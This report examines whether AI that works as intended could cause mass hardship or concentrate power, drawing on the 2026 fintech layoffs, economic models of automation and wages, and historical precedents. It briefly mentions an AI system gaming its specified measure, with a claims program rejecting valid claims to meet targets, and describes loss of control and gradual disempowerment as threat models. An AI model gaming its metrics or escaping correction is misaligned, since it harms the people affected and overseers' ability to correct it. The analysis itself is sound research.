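# Can AI cause large-scale harm while working as intended? Job displacement, concentrated wealth and shifts of power

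## What would count as large-scale harm from AI that works as intended?

AI systems might do just what the companies and governments running them ask and still leave large numbers of people much worse off, by making human work less valuable and moving income and power towards whoever owns the systems. Most discussion of danger from AI is about other cases, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not want or a person uses it against others. Economists study harm from AI that works as intended through automation and inequality. Researchers in AI governance, who study how institutions should handle the technology, mostly call it structural risk.

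The payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, shows how large-scale job displacement might begin. On 26 February 2026 Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team, using AI tools the company was building, could do more and better work (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). The company was healthy, with gross profit of $2.87 billion in the previous quarter, up 24% on the year, and its shares rose nearly 18% the day after the announcement (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Dorsey expected most companies to make similar changes within a year. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, told Angelo's magazine that once a few companies start, competition may push others to follow. By May other financial-technology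 firms were cutting jobs too. PayPal planned to shed more than 4,500 of roughly 23,800 jobs, and hours after that news the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a 14% cut (Crowdfund Insider, 2026, *PayPal’s Job Cuts Highlight Fintech’s Cost-Cutting Efforts but Recent Recalls Raise Questions*).

The causes of Block's cut are less clear than its announcement suggested. Dorsey attributed part of the cut to overhiring during the pandemic, and Angelo cites an Oxford Economics report from January 2026 which found that many layoffs blamed on AI had the same origin. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied to Fortune (2026) that bloat was the explanation. Under the company's targets, gross profit per employee would double to about $2 million in 2026, but much of that increase comes from dividing by fewer people. In August Dorsey said that Block was shipping products faster with the smaller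 staff (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter operating income then nearly doubled, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost all of the rise to consumer lending. PayPal had slowing growth and a new chief executive with a turnaround plan, and Coinbase blamed a volatile crypto market as well as AI. So nobody can show that AI caused all these cuts, or that one firm copied another.

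Suppose a company replaces staff with software that does the work to specification and costs less. Its rivals adopt the software too, because they would otherwise lose on price. Everyone obeys the law, no engineer has made a mistake, and no manager wants to harm the former employees.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how such a chain could leave everyone in it worse off, including owners. In the model, identical firms sell to a market in which workers spend part of their wages. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker earns 100 and an AI system does the same task for 30, so replacing the worker saves the firm 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves them 70 short. Because they used to spend half of any income on what these firms sell, the firms together lose 35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that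 automated bears only 3.5 of that loss and its rivals bear the other 31.5.

Each further task costs more to automate than the last, so a firm deciding alone keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI to the next task reaches 66.5, which is its saving minus its own small share of the lost sales. Firms deciding together would stop when that cost reached 35. Firms deciding alone therefore automate nearly twice as much as they would together, and the ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. Foreseeing the lost sales does not change this, because automating up to 66.5 is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and so would automate less.

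The basic version of the model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that the gap remains. The result depends most on how much income displaced workers recover. If they quickly find work at the same pay, no sales are lost and the trap disappears. The model shows that rational firms can cause harm without error or malice, but it does not measure how much harm they cause.

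### Accident, misuse and structure

For some years, people working on AI policy sorted risks into misuse and accidents, which left no obvious place for a case like this. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious aims, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories focus attention on the culprit or faulty machine at the last step before the harm, and so on remedies such as punishment and better engineering, although the causes often lie much further back.

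One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody was misusing them. But on one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed.

One way to apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is to ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person or organisation had behaved differently. The answer is usually yes for a terrorist with a drone or a careless engineer, but in a structural case the danger would be about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. The mechanisms they list include labour displacement, if AI makes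 it more attractive to replace workers with capital, and monopolistic markets, if AI favours large firms. If Dorsey had kept his 4,000 employees, another company would have been first to make such cuts, provided Korinek is right about competition.

The idea has since entered AI companies' own thinking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. The plan leaves these risks out because each tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions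 that a developer is badly placed to supply. That is a reasonable division of labour, but even if the plan achieved everything it set out to do, it would not address cases like Block.

Other classifications cover similar harms under different labels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a class of "systemic risks" that includes mass unemployment and power concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has separate entries for AI-driven concentration of power and resources and for AI that destabilises economic and social systems built on human effort. Including a harm in a classification doesn't show that it is happening. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that AI systems use to act on their own, judged in March 2026 that the structural risks of such systems were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised.

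The categories also overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. One can call that an accident, bad judgement or the product of bad incentives, and each description is partly right. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, uses the crash to argue that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category. On that view it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how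 much incentives contributed to a given harm and how much changing them would help. One of the post's writers added in a comment that failures are often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that sorting them by which one "mostly" applies may only confuse people.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that calling a harm an "accident" excuses people who should have known better, while calling it "misuse" implies a villain. He thinks the usual case is a somewhat selfish person who accepts some risk to everyone in return for a large private gain. In the discussion that followed, he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Several readers disagreed about the word. Steven Byrnes pointed out that everyone calls Three Mile Island an accident, even though the official commission on it assigned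 plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, thought calling a harm "structural" excused people more, since it suggests that no particular person was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point.

A comment under the *Clarifications* post lists the law's finer distinctions in descending order: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and true accident. A board that replaces half its staff knows that those people will lose their pay, so that loss counts as oblique intent. The fall in spending across a whole market is a less obvious consequence of any one firm's decision, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model every firm foresees it and automates anyway. A great many people can therefore have known about a harm that nobody meant to cause.

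### Whose intention?

"Intended" is just as ambiguous and has at least three meanings. It can mean that a system meets its specification (the written targets and rules its builders gave it), that it does what its operator wants, or that it serves the people it affects, including those who lost their jobs to it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, shows formally that the behaviour that scores highest on a specified measure may violate the requirements its designers had in mind. For example, a claims-handling program might meet its target for closed cases by rejecting valid claims, which the insurer never wanted. This kind of accident is familiar. In the harder cases, the system meets its specification and the operator is pleased with the result.

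Because the second and third readings differ, the word "alignment" needs care. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what a particular person or group wants, so any claim that a system is aligned has to say with whom. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI aligned with its users' goals would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly add to that risk. Large-scale harm doesn't require malice either. In the exchange under Krueger's post, Byrnes imagined two countries at war, each with an AI that helps its generals win, and the two systems together kill everyone. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended that outcome, and suggested treating intentions as incomplete specifications. This seems right for economic cases too. A firm wants its invoices processed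 cheaply and has no view on what happens to the town where the clerks lived.

This report's question concerns the first two readings of "working as intended". Under the third, the answer is no almost by definition, since a system that serves everyone it affects could hardly ruin large numbers of them. The developer's intentions count as well as the operator's, so the question excludes cases where a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack. A ruler who uses obedient AI to seize power is a borderline case, because the AI works as intended but the harm comes from a deliberate plan rather than ordinary markets.

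### How bad is large-scale?

People who worry about this danger have very different outcomes in mind. Evidence for one outcome is often not evidence for another, so this section separates three levels of harm.

1. Mass hardship. Very many people lose income or security and cannot replace it. They may still have votes, unions and courts, and with them a way back.
2. Lasting loss of political influence by most people. A small group gains durable control over decisions that affect everyone else, which is what "power concentration" means here. The majority might be fed and housed and still have no means of changing the arrangement.
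3. Permanent loss of influence by all humans, the owners and rulers included.

Sienicki and Sienicki define the third level as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, with no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen while people survive and even prosper. Handing over decisions temporarily does not qualify, nor does dependence that people could still reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts, one for outcomes that pass through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one for those that do not. An analyst who looks only for a disaster in effect sets the second part to zero without giving a reason. The second part includes gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

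Their framework is less useful for the second level. They describe human agency on a notional scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledge that the scale does not settle how influence is divided among people, so a world run by a few hundred humans has no clear place on it. For the billions without a say, the difference between the second and third levels might be slight, but the two have different causes and perhaps different remedies.

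None of the three levels requires loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims their operators do not want and people can no longer stop or correct them. Loss of control could lead to the third level more directly.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set a test for arguments that concentrated power will lead to catastrophe. Showing that power is concentrated is not enough; the argument must also explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. (They add that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either.) Block's job cuts fall far short of meeting this test. The company became more profitable per employee, its shareholders gained and several thousand people had to look for work, but the country still had elections, taxes and a labour market as means of correction. The test is a good check on loose reasoning, but it gives no probabilities.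 It would also be too strict as a condition for acting, because nobody can observe that correction has failed until it has.

The labour share is the part of a country's or sector's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms. If a sector earns 100 and pays 60 to its workers, its labour share is 60%. If software then replaces half of those workers, the sector's labour share falls, but the national share may not, because the workers it replaced may find equally good jobs elsewhere.

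The argument for large-scale harm has four steps. First, human work loses value, so wages or jobs shrink and labour's share of income falls. Second, ownership concentrates, so capital's growing share of income goes to few people. This step could be avoided if pension funds or the public held the assets widely. Third, institutions stop depending on most people, because firms no longer need their labour and governments no longer need the taxes on it. Fourth, elections, taxes, courts and protest can no longer correct the outcome. The first step could produce mass hardship almost by itself if displaced workers recovered little of their income. A lasting loss of political influence for most people requires all four steps, and a permanent loss for all humans also requires that the owners themselves become unable to change course.

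## Have ordinary markets caused harm on this scale before?

Large groups of people have lost the value of their work before, and in Bengal in 1943 this contributed to deaths from famine. Britain's early industrialisation, the Bengal famine and the rise of Chinese exports to the United States all left enough evidence to test the argument, although economists dispute the figures in each case.

### Britain's early factories

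The Industrial Revolution eventually made British workers far richer, but for about two generations most of the gain seems to have gone to other people. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while average real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, about when this period of slow wage growth was ending.

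If a worker in 1780 produced goods worth 100 and earned 60, then on these figures a worker in 1840 would have produced goods worth 146 and earned about 67. The amount left for the owners of capital and land would have nearly doubled, from 40 to 79.

Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. New techniques made each worker more productive, but machines and labour were poor substitutes for each other. A growing mill town also needed housing and other infrastructure roughly in proportion to its workforce. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for this investment had to come from profits and rents. While capital was scarce, its owners took most of the gain, and the profit rate roughly doubled. They reinvested some of these profits, and by the middle of the century investment had caught up with the technology. After that, wages rose along with output.

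Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that labour's share of income fell. Using newer national accounts, he found a smaller gap between output and pay. Even with Allen's own method, he put the rise in output per worker at 39% rather than 46%. He also distinguished what a wage could buy from what it cost the employer relative to the price of the product. Because cotton goods and other exports were rapidly getting cheaper, a wage that bought the worker little more could still take a larger part of what the employer's goods sold for. On this measure, labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords.

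Crafts also estimates that population growth up to 1820 would have lowered wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so even a small rise was a good result. Other historians estimate that real wages grew by 35% or even 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. It is therefore doubtful that machines cut labour's share of income across the whole British economy, though there is better evidence that ordinary people's living standards rose slowly.

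The evidence about handloom weavers, who made cloth at home, is much clearer. Spinning machines produced large amounts of cheap yarn in the 1780s, but people still had to weave it by hand. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017), the number of weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and for a time they earned very well.

Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a weaver earned about 240 old pence a week in 1806, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. The weaver's pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830, while factory pay stayed at around 120 pence up to 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy about 281 pounds of provisions around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early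 1820s.

Weavers had few better jobs to move to. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for factory discipline. Even cotton workers with factory jobs saw little increase in real pay between about 1820 and 1850.

The power loom can't explain the whole fall in weavers' pay. Pay had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of weavers kept growing as pay fell, so overcrowding probably caused some of the fall before the machines became common. But power looms did eventually replace most hand weaving. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven by power rose from 5% to 95%.

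The weavers' earlier high wages had made those machines worth developing. Allen calculates that a crude loom making 35 passes of the shuttle a minute could compete with weavers at boom-time wages. If weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, relative to building labourers, the loom would have needed to make about 70. High wages therefore made it profitable to use even a crude loom, which engineers then improved.

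In explaining the later recovery, Allen stresses the accumulation of capital, while Acemoglu and Johnson point to new kinds of work in railways, engineering and offices, and to a change in political power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Wages and conditions improved more widely after about 1850, as voting rights expanded and trade unions gained the power to negotiate. In both explanations, employers still needed large numbers of workers.

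### Bengal in 1943

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that famine depends on whether people can get hold of food, which they may be unable to do even when there is enough of it. What they can get depends on what they own, which might be land, a fishing boat or only the ability to work, and on the terms on which they can turn this into food, by growing it, trading for it or claiming benefits from the state. Sen called all the combinations of goods that a person could lawfully obtain in these ways their "entitlement". If none of those combinations contains enough food, they will starve unless somebody gives them charity.

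For someone who lives by selling one thing, the calculation is simple:

most food they can get = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food

A labourer can therefore starve because nobody is hiring, wages have fallen or food prices have risen. Sen calls this a trade entitlement failure. A farmer whose own crop fails suffers a direct entitlement failure.

Records from around Bolpur, a town in western Bengal, show how quickly wages fell behind the price of rice. In December 1941 an unskilled farm labourer earned 0.37 rupees a day and rice cost 0.14 rupees a seer (a little under a kilogram), so a day's wage bought about 2.5 kilograms. By May 1943 the wage had risen to 0.50 rupees, but rice cost 0.78 rupees a seer, so a day's wage bought only about 0.6 kilograms. Labourers had to feed their families on this wage, and they could not always find work.

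An official inquiry estimated that the famine killed about 1.5 million people, but Sen thought it killed around three million. Many of the victims died from epidemics that the famine helped spread. Yet Sen calculated that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After corrections for poor crop statistics, wheat imports and population growth, the supply of grain per head was still about 9% higher than in 1941.

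The victims' occupations fit the theory. In a survey of 386 villages, 1.3% of families living by peasant farming or share-cropping became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers' families and 9.6% of fishing families. Share-croppers, who farmed another person's land for part of the crop, received rice they could eat, while labourers received money that bought less each month. Barbers suffered too, because by the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941. Some people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting, and this did not violate their entitlements, in Sen's sense, because they had no legal claim to the food.

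Sen traced the price rise largely to the war. The government paid for much of its military spending by printing money, which raised some people's incomes and left others behind. A poor winter harvest then set off hoarding and speculation. Officials had banned rice exports between provinces, which kept out supplies that might have lowered the price. They also removed larger boats from the rivers in case Japan invaded, which damaged fishing and transport. Meanwhile, public schemes protected more than a million workers in Calcutta and their families from starvation. London refused to divert enough ships to bring in more food.

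Critics think Sen gave too little weight to the food shortage. The official inquiry named a serious shortage of rice as the main cause. Mohiuddin Alamgir argued that many districts had a drastic shortfall between April and October 1943 that annual totals did not show. Sen replied that a shortage for some people and not others was exactly what his theory described. *The Bengal Famine*, by the economist Peter Bowbrick, puts more weight on the cyclone of October 1942, which flooded about 4,000 square miles, and on the fungus and root-rot that followed. Rice prices in rural areas doubled within a month of the poor harvest. Bowbrick's later *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020) accuses Sen of systematically misrepresenting the evidence.

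That accusation is polemical, but the supply figures are open to doubt. Statisticians had long criticised Bengal's crop estimates, and nobody recorded how much rice from earlier harvests people still held at the start of 1943. In *Entitlement, Shortage and the 1943 Bengal Famine* (2003), the historian Mark Tauger cites rice research stations whose yields fell much more steeply in 1942 than the official estimates did.

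Part of the dispute comes from treating the entitlement approach and a food shortage as rival explanations. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, points out that under Sen's definitions every famine works through what people own or the terms on which they can turn it into food. A failed harvest can worsen those terms. Evidence of a large shortage would therefore count against Sen's account of Bengal as starvation amid plenty, but it would not refute the general approach. One would still need to explain why fishermen and labourers fared so much worse than share-croppers.

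### The China shock

Trade can devalue people's work much as automation does, since a factory loses orders to a cheaper competitor whether that competitor uses robots or is based in China. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured one such case in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Some zones specialised in goods that China was starting to export in large quantities, while others faced little Chinese competition. They compared how employment changed in the two groups between 1990 and 2007.

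Imports from China might also rise because American shoppers wanted more of a product, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson used the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from China's growing capacity to export. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of a zone's working-age population with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period to competition from Chinese imports.

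Job losses also spread to suppliers and to businesses that depended on factory workers' spending. The three economists, working with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, estimated the wider losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011 in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016).

Many economists had expected people to move away or find other work fairly quickly. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the places most exposed to import competition still had lower employment rates and incomes per person in 2019 than they would otherwise have had, even though growth in that competition had levelled off around 2010. Few people had left, apart from immigrants and younger adults.

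*Places versus People* (2025), a further study with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers. It found that the total number of jobs in the affected places had more than recovered after 2010, although the share of people in work remained low. Most of the new jobs were in services such as health care, education and retail, and they went largely to young adults and immigrants. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully made up their lost earnings.

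The effect on national employment is less certain than the local damage. Comparing places shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but it can miss gains that reached the whole country. Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei and colleagues (2018) took into account American firms that used cheaper Chinese parts and materials, and concluded that trade with China had raised employment overall. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2019) found that some companies had replaced manufacturing jobs with service jobs, often in areas with more educated workers. New jobs elsewhere would have done little for laid-off furniture makers in North Carolina.

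### How far the comparison goes

The looms worked, the importers supplied cheaper goods and most of the rice changed hands lawfully. Mass hardship evidently doesn't require a malfunction or anyone who wants it. But new machinery doesn't usually cause mass hardship. When factories took over spinning, weaving soon absorbed many of the displaced workers, which is partly why economists of the time expected the power loom to be harmless. These precedents were chosen because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such changes cause harm.

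Governments contributed to the harm in every case. Britain was at war with France for much of the weavers' decline, and its laws kept workers from organising. Bengal was under colonial rule during the Second World War. The US government chose to open trade with China and gave displaced workers only limited help. None of these harms was purely a market effect, but AI will also enter markets that governments shape.

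The cases give weaker support to the idea that markets can permanently take away most people's political influence. None of them shows a prosperous majority losing power because its work was no longer needed. Lancashire's weavers and Bengal's landless labourers had very little political influence to begin with, which made it easier for governments to neglect them and appears to have made the economic harm worse. British workers gained the vote over the following century, and American factory workers never lost it.

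These cases do show what recovery depended on. British employers needed more workers as they added machines, and unions could threaten to strike. New industries created jobs in American towns, though mostly for people other than the workers who had been displaced. Bengal's destitute had no such leverage. Relief came late, after *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, had campaigned with reports and photographs. The food crisis eased with grain from outside the province and an outstanding winter harvest.

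If AI could also do the new jobs that growth creates, employers might no longer need people, and strikes would then lose most of their power. That would not by itself abolish votes or public benefits. Sen argued that such benefits, rather than high average incomes, kept the unemployed in Britain and America from starving. How secure those benefits would be if governments no longer depended on people's work is a separate problem.

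David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew that opinion two years later, probably influenced by the weavers' distress. In a letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he added that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need to hire anyone. The power loom never came close to that, because people still had to mind it, repair it and keep the mill's accounts.

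## What happens to wages when machines can do most work?

Past machines raised wages in the long run mainly because people still had to do part of the work, as with the power loom, and the number of machines could grow much faster than the number of people. This made labour a bottleneck, meaning that output could not grow much without more of it, so employers bid up wages.

*The economics of transformative AI*, a talk posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the centuries before industrialisation, when the scarce input was land rather than labour. An extra labourer on the same fields added little to the harvest and earned barely enough to live on.

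Since then labour has stayed scarce even in industries that look highly automated. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that owners of capital get only about half the value of American computers and electronics across the whole supply chain. Workers get the other half, because people still do much of the work of supplying the factories and making their machines.

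If machines could do that work too, a firm could expand without hiring anyone. In economists' models, wages can then soar, stagnate or fall below the cost of food, depending mostly on a handful of assumptions.

### A falling share and falling pay

One common way to describe a whole economy is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight capital has in production. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. Then s is about 0.5 if firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, and about 2 if they use 20% more.

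When firms compete for workers, they pay each one roughly what one more worker would add to output. In this formula, that wage is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/s). Let a be 0.4 and L be 1. With one unit of capital, output is 1, the wage is 0.6 and the labour share is 60%, whatever the value of s. The table shows what happens when capital grows to 100 units and the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity (s) | Output | Wage | Change in wage | Labour share |
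|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 2.7 times higher | 99% |
| 1 | 6.31 | 3.79 | 6.3 times higher | 60% |
| 2 | 21.16 | 2.76 | 4.6 times higher | 13% |
| Unlimited | 40.6 | 0.6 | none | 1.5% |

With s at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6), so output can never exceed 1.67 however many machines there are. Labour is the bottleneck, and workers get nearly all the income. With s at 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.4√K + 0.6)², and output grows without limit as machines are added. When K is 100, workers get 13% of an output of 21.16, or about 2.8, which is more than the 1.6 they get from 99% of an output of 1.66 when s is 0.5.

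A vanishing labour share and falling pay are therefore different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Even when machines are perfect substitutes for people, as in the last row, adding more machines doesn't change the wage. Pay would fall only through something this example leaves out.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes one possible outcome, using a model that separates AI from other capital. In its calibration, more AI lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1. With the amount of other capital held fixed, more AI lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about 3.

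Estimates for the past are mostly lower than that. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, put the American elasticity between capital and labour at 0.92 for 1954 to 2019, and cite earlier studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity may not be stable. These estimates also come from economies in which machines could not do most jobs. AI that could do them would change the formula, so a low elasticity in the past is weak evidence about the future.

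Autor and Kausik also estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth over those 65 years. They argue that automation reduces workers' share of output but lets firms use plentiful capital for more tasks, which raises output enough to make up for the smaller share. They add that this would not hold if labour's share fell because employers had gained market power.

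The size of their estimate is also doubtful because it depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest case of their formula, with s equal to 1, the labour share that maximises wages is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. With $200 of capital per hour, that share is 19%, but measuring the same capital as 20,000 cents gives 10%, although nothing about the economy has changed. Their general point, that a smaller labour share can go with higher pay, doesn't depend on this number.

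### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the extreme case of automation. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, assumes that people learn how to use a finite amount of computing to do every kind of valuable work, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He calls the first assumption AGI. It makes automating everything possible, but not necessarily worth the cost.

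Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, feeding people or advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount without holding back growth or becoming enormously expensive. His tentative examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

All bottleneck work ends up automated in this model. If only people maintained power stations while computers expanded everything else, maintenance would hold back growth and become more and more valuable, until it was worth using computing power to automate it. People might still do some maintenance alongside the machines. Some supplementary work might stay entirely human, because automating it would use computing power that is more valuable elsewhere.

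Wages then depend on how much computing a person saves. Suppose reproducing an hour of an electrician's work takes 20 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $3. The electrician's hour saves $60 of computing, so an employer would pay up to $60 for it and would use a machine if the electrician charged more. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

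The wage therefore settles at a fixed level while output keeps growing with computing, and the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo estimates very roughly that a human brain may perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10^21. In the distant future the computers' total might reach 10^54, which would make the contribution of a few billion brains negligible. But on the same figures, the world's brains together have about 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of its computers today, so it could be a long time before the labour share gets close to zero.

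Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving a small but representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they produce things the old way and earn what they used to. This move can't increase total output, because a competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most to output. The workers must therefore add at least as much outside the zone as inside it, and in this model they are paid what they add.

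The result applies to total wages, and individual workers could do much worse. If computing power limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, though people in a given occupation may fall behind for a while. If know-how is the limit, automation arrives in jumps. Workers who are the only source of an essential skill earn a large premium, then lose it all at once when a system learns the last task that only they could do.

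Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's chapter, accept much of this but doubt that workers would gain. Their most important objection is that the pre-AGI economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing at all, while today's economy is already partly automated and many workers earn more because of it. Wages under full automation could therefore be higher than in an economy without computers but still lower than they are today. They also cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

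They also object to the assumptions in Restrepo's model. Doubling labour and computing doubles output in the model, but scarce materials such as rare minerals might prevent that. The model also leaves out how people's spending shifts towards things like health care and education as they get richer. And if owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, workers might not be paid what they add to output.

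Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing indefinitely. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015 to 2018, though specialised AI chips and better algorithms have made up for much of this. A firm may also keep its staff long after a machine could do their work, because the machine costs more. One study they cite found that people would stay cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These obstacles would delay the outcome Restrepo describes but not prevent it, unless computing power stopped growing altogether.

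### Wages that rise and then collapse

Wages might fall well before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. In the model, people can do any task, and one unit of labour does as much as one unit of capital within an automated task.

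Each newly automated task affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, because firms can use plentiful machines where they used to need scarce people. It also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, where they compete with the people already doing them. Early on, the gain in output is larger and wages rise, but later so few tasks are left for people that the added competition outweighs the gain and wages fall.

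Labour stays scarce only while capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. That threshold is 1 unit of capital per unit of labour when half of all tasks are automated, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Once automation raises the threshold above the capital available per worker, some people have to work on tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

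In one of their examples, there are 10 units of capital per unit of labour. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, returning to what they would have been without automation by the time machines can do 91% of tasks. The tasks are strong complements, meaning that firms can hardly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. This doesn't protect workers, because the point at which they stop being scarce depends only on how much capital there is and how many tasks are automated.

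Korinek and Suh then let people save and invest, and simulate four futures.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

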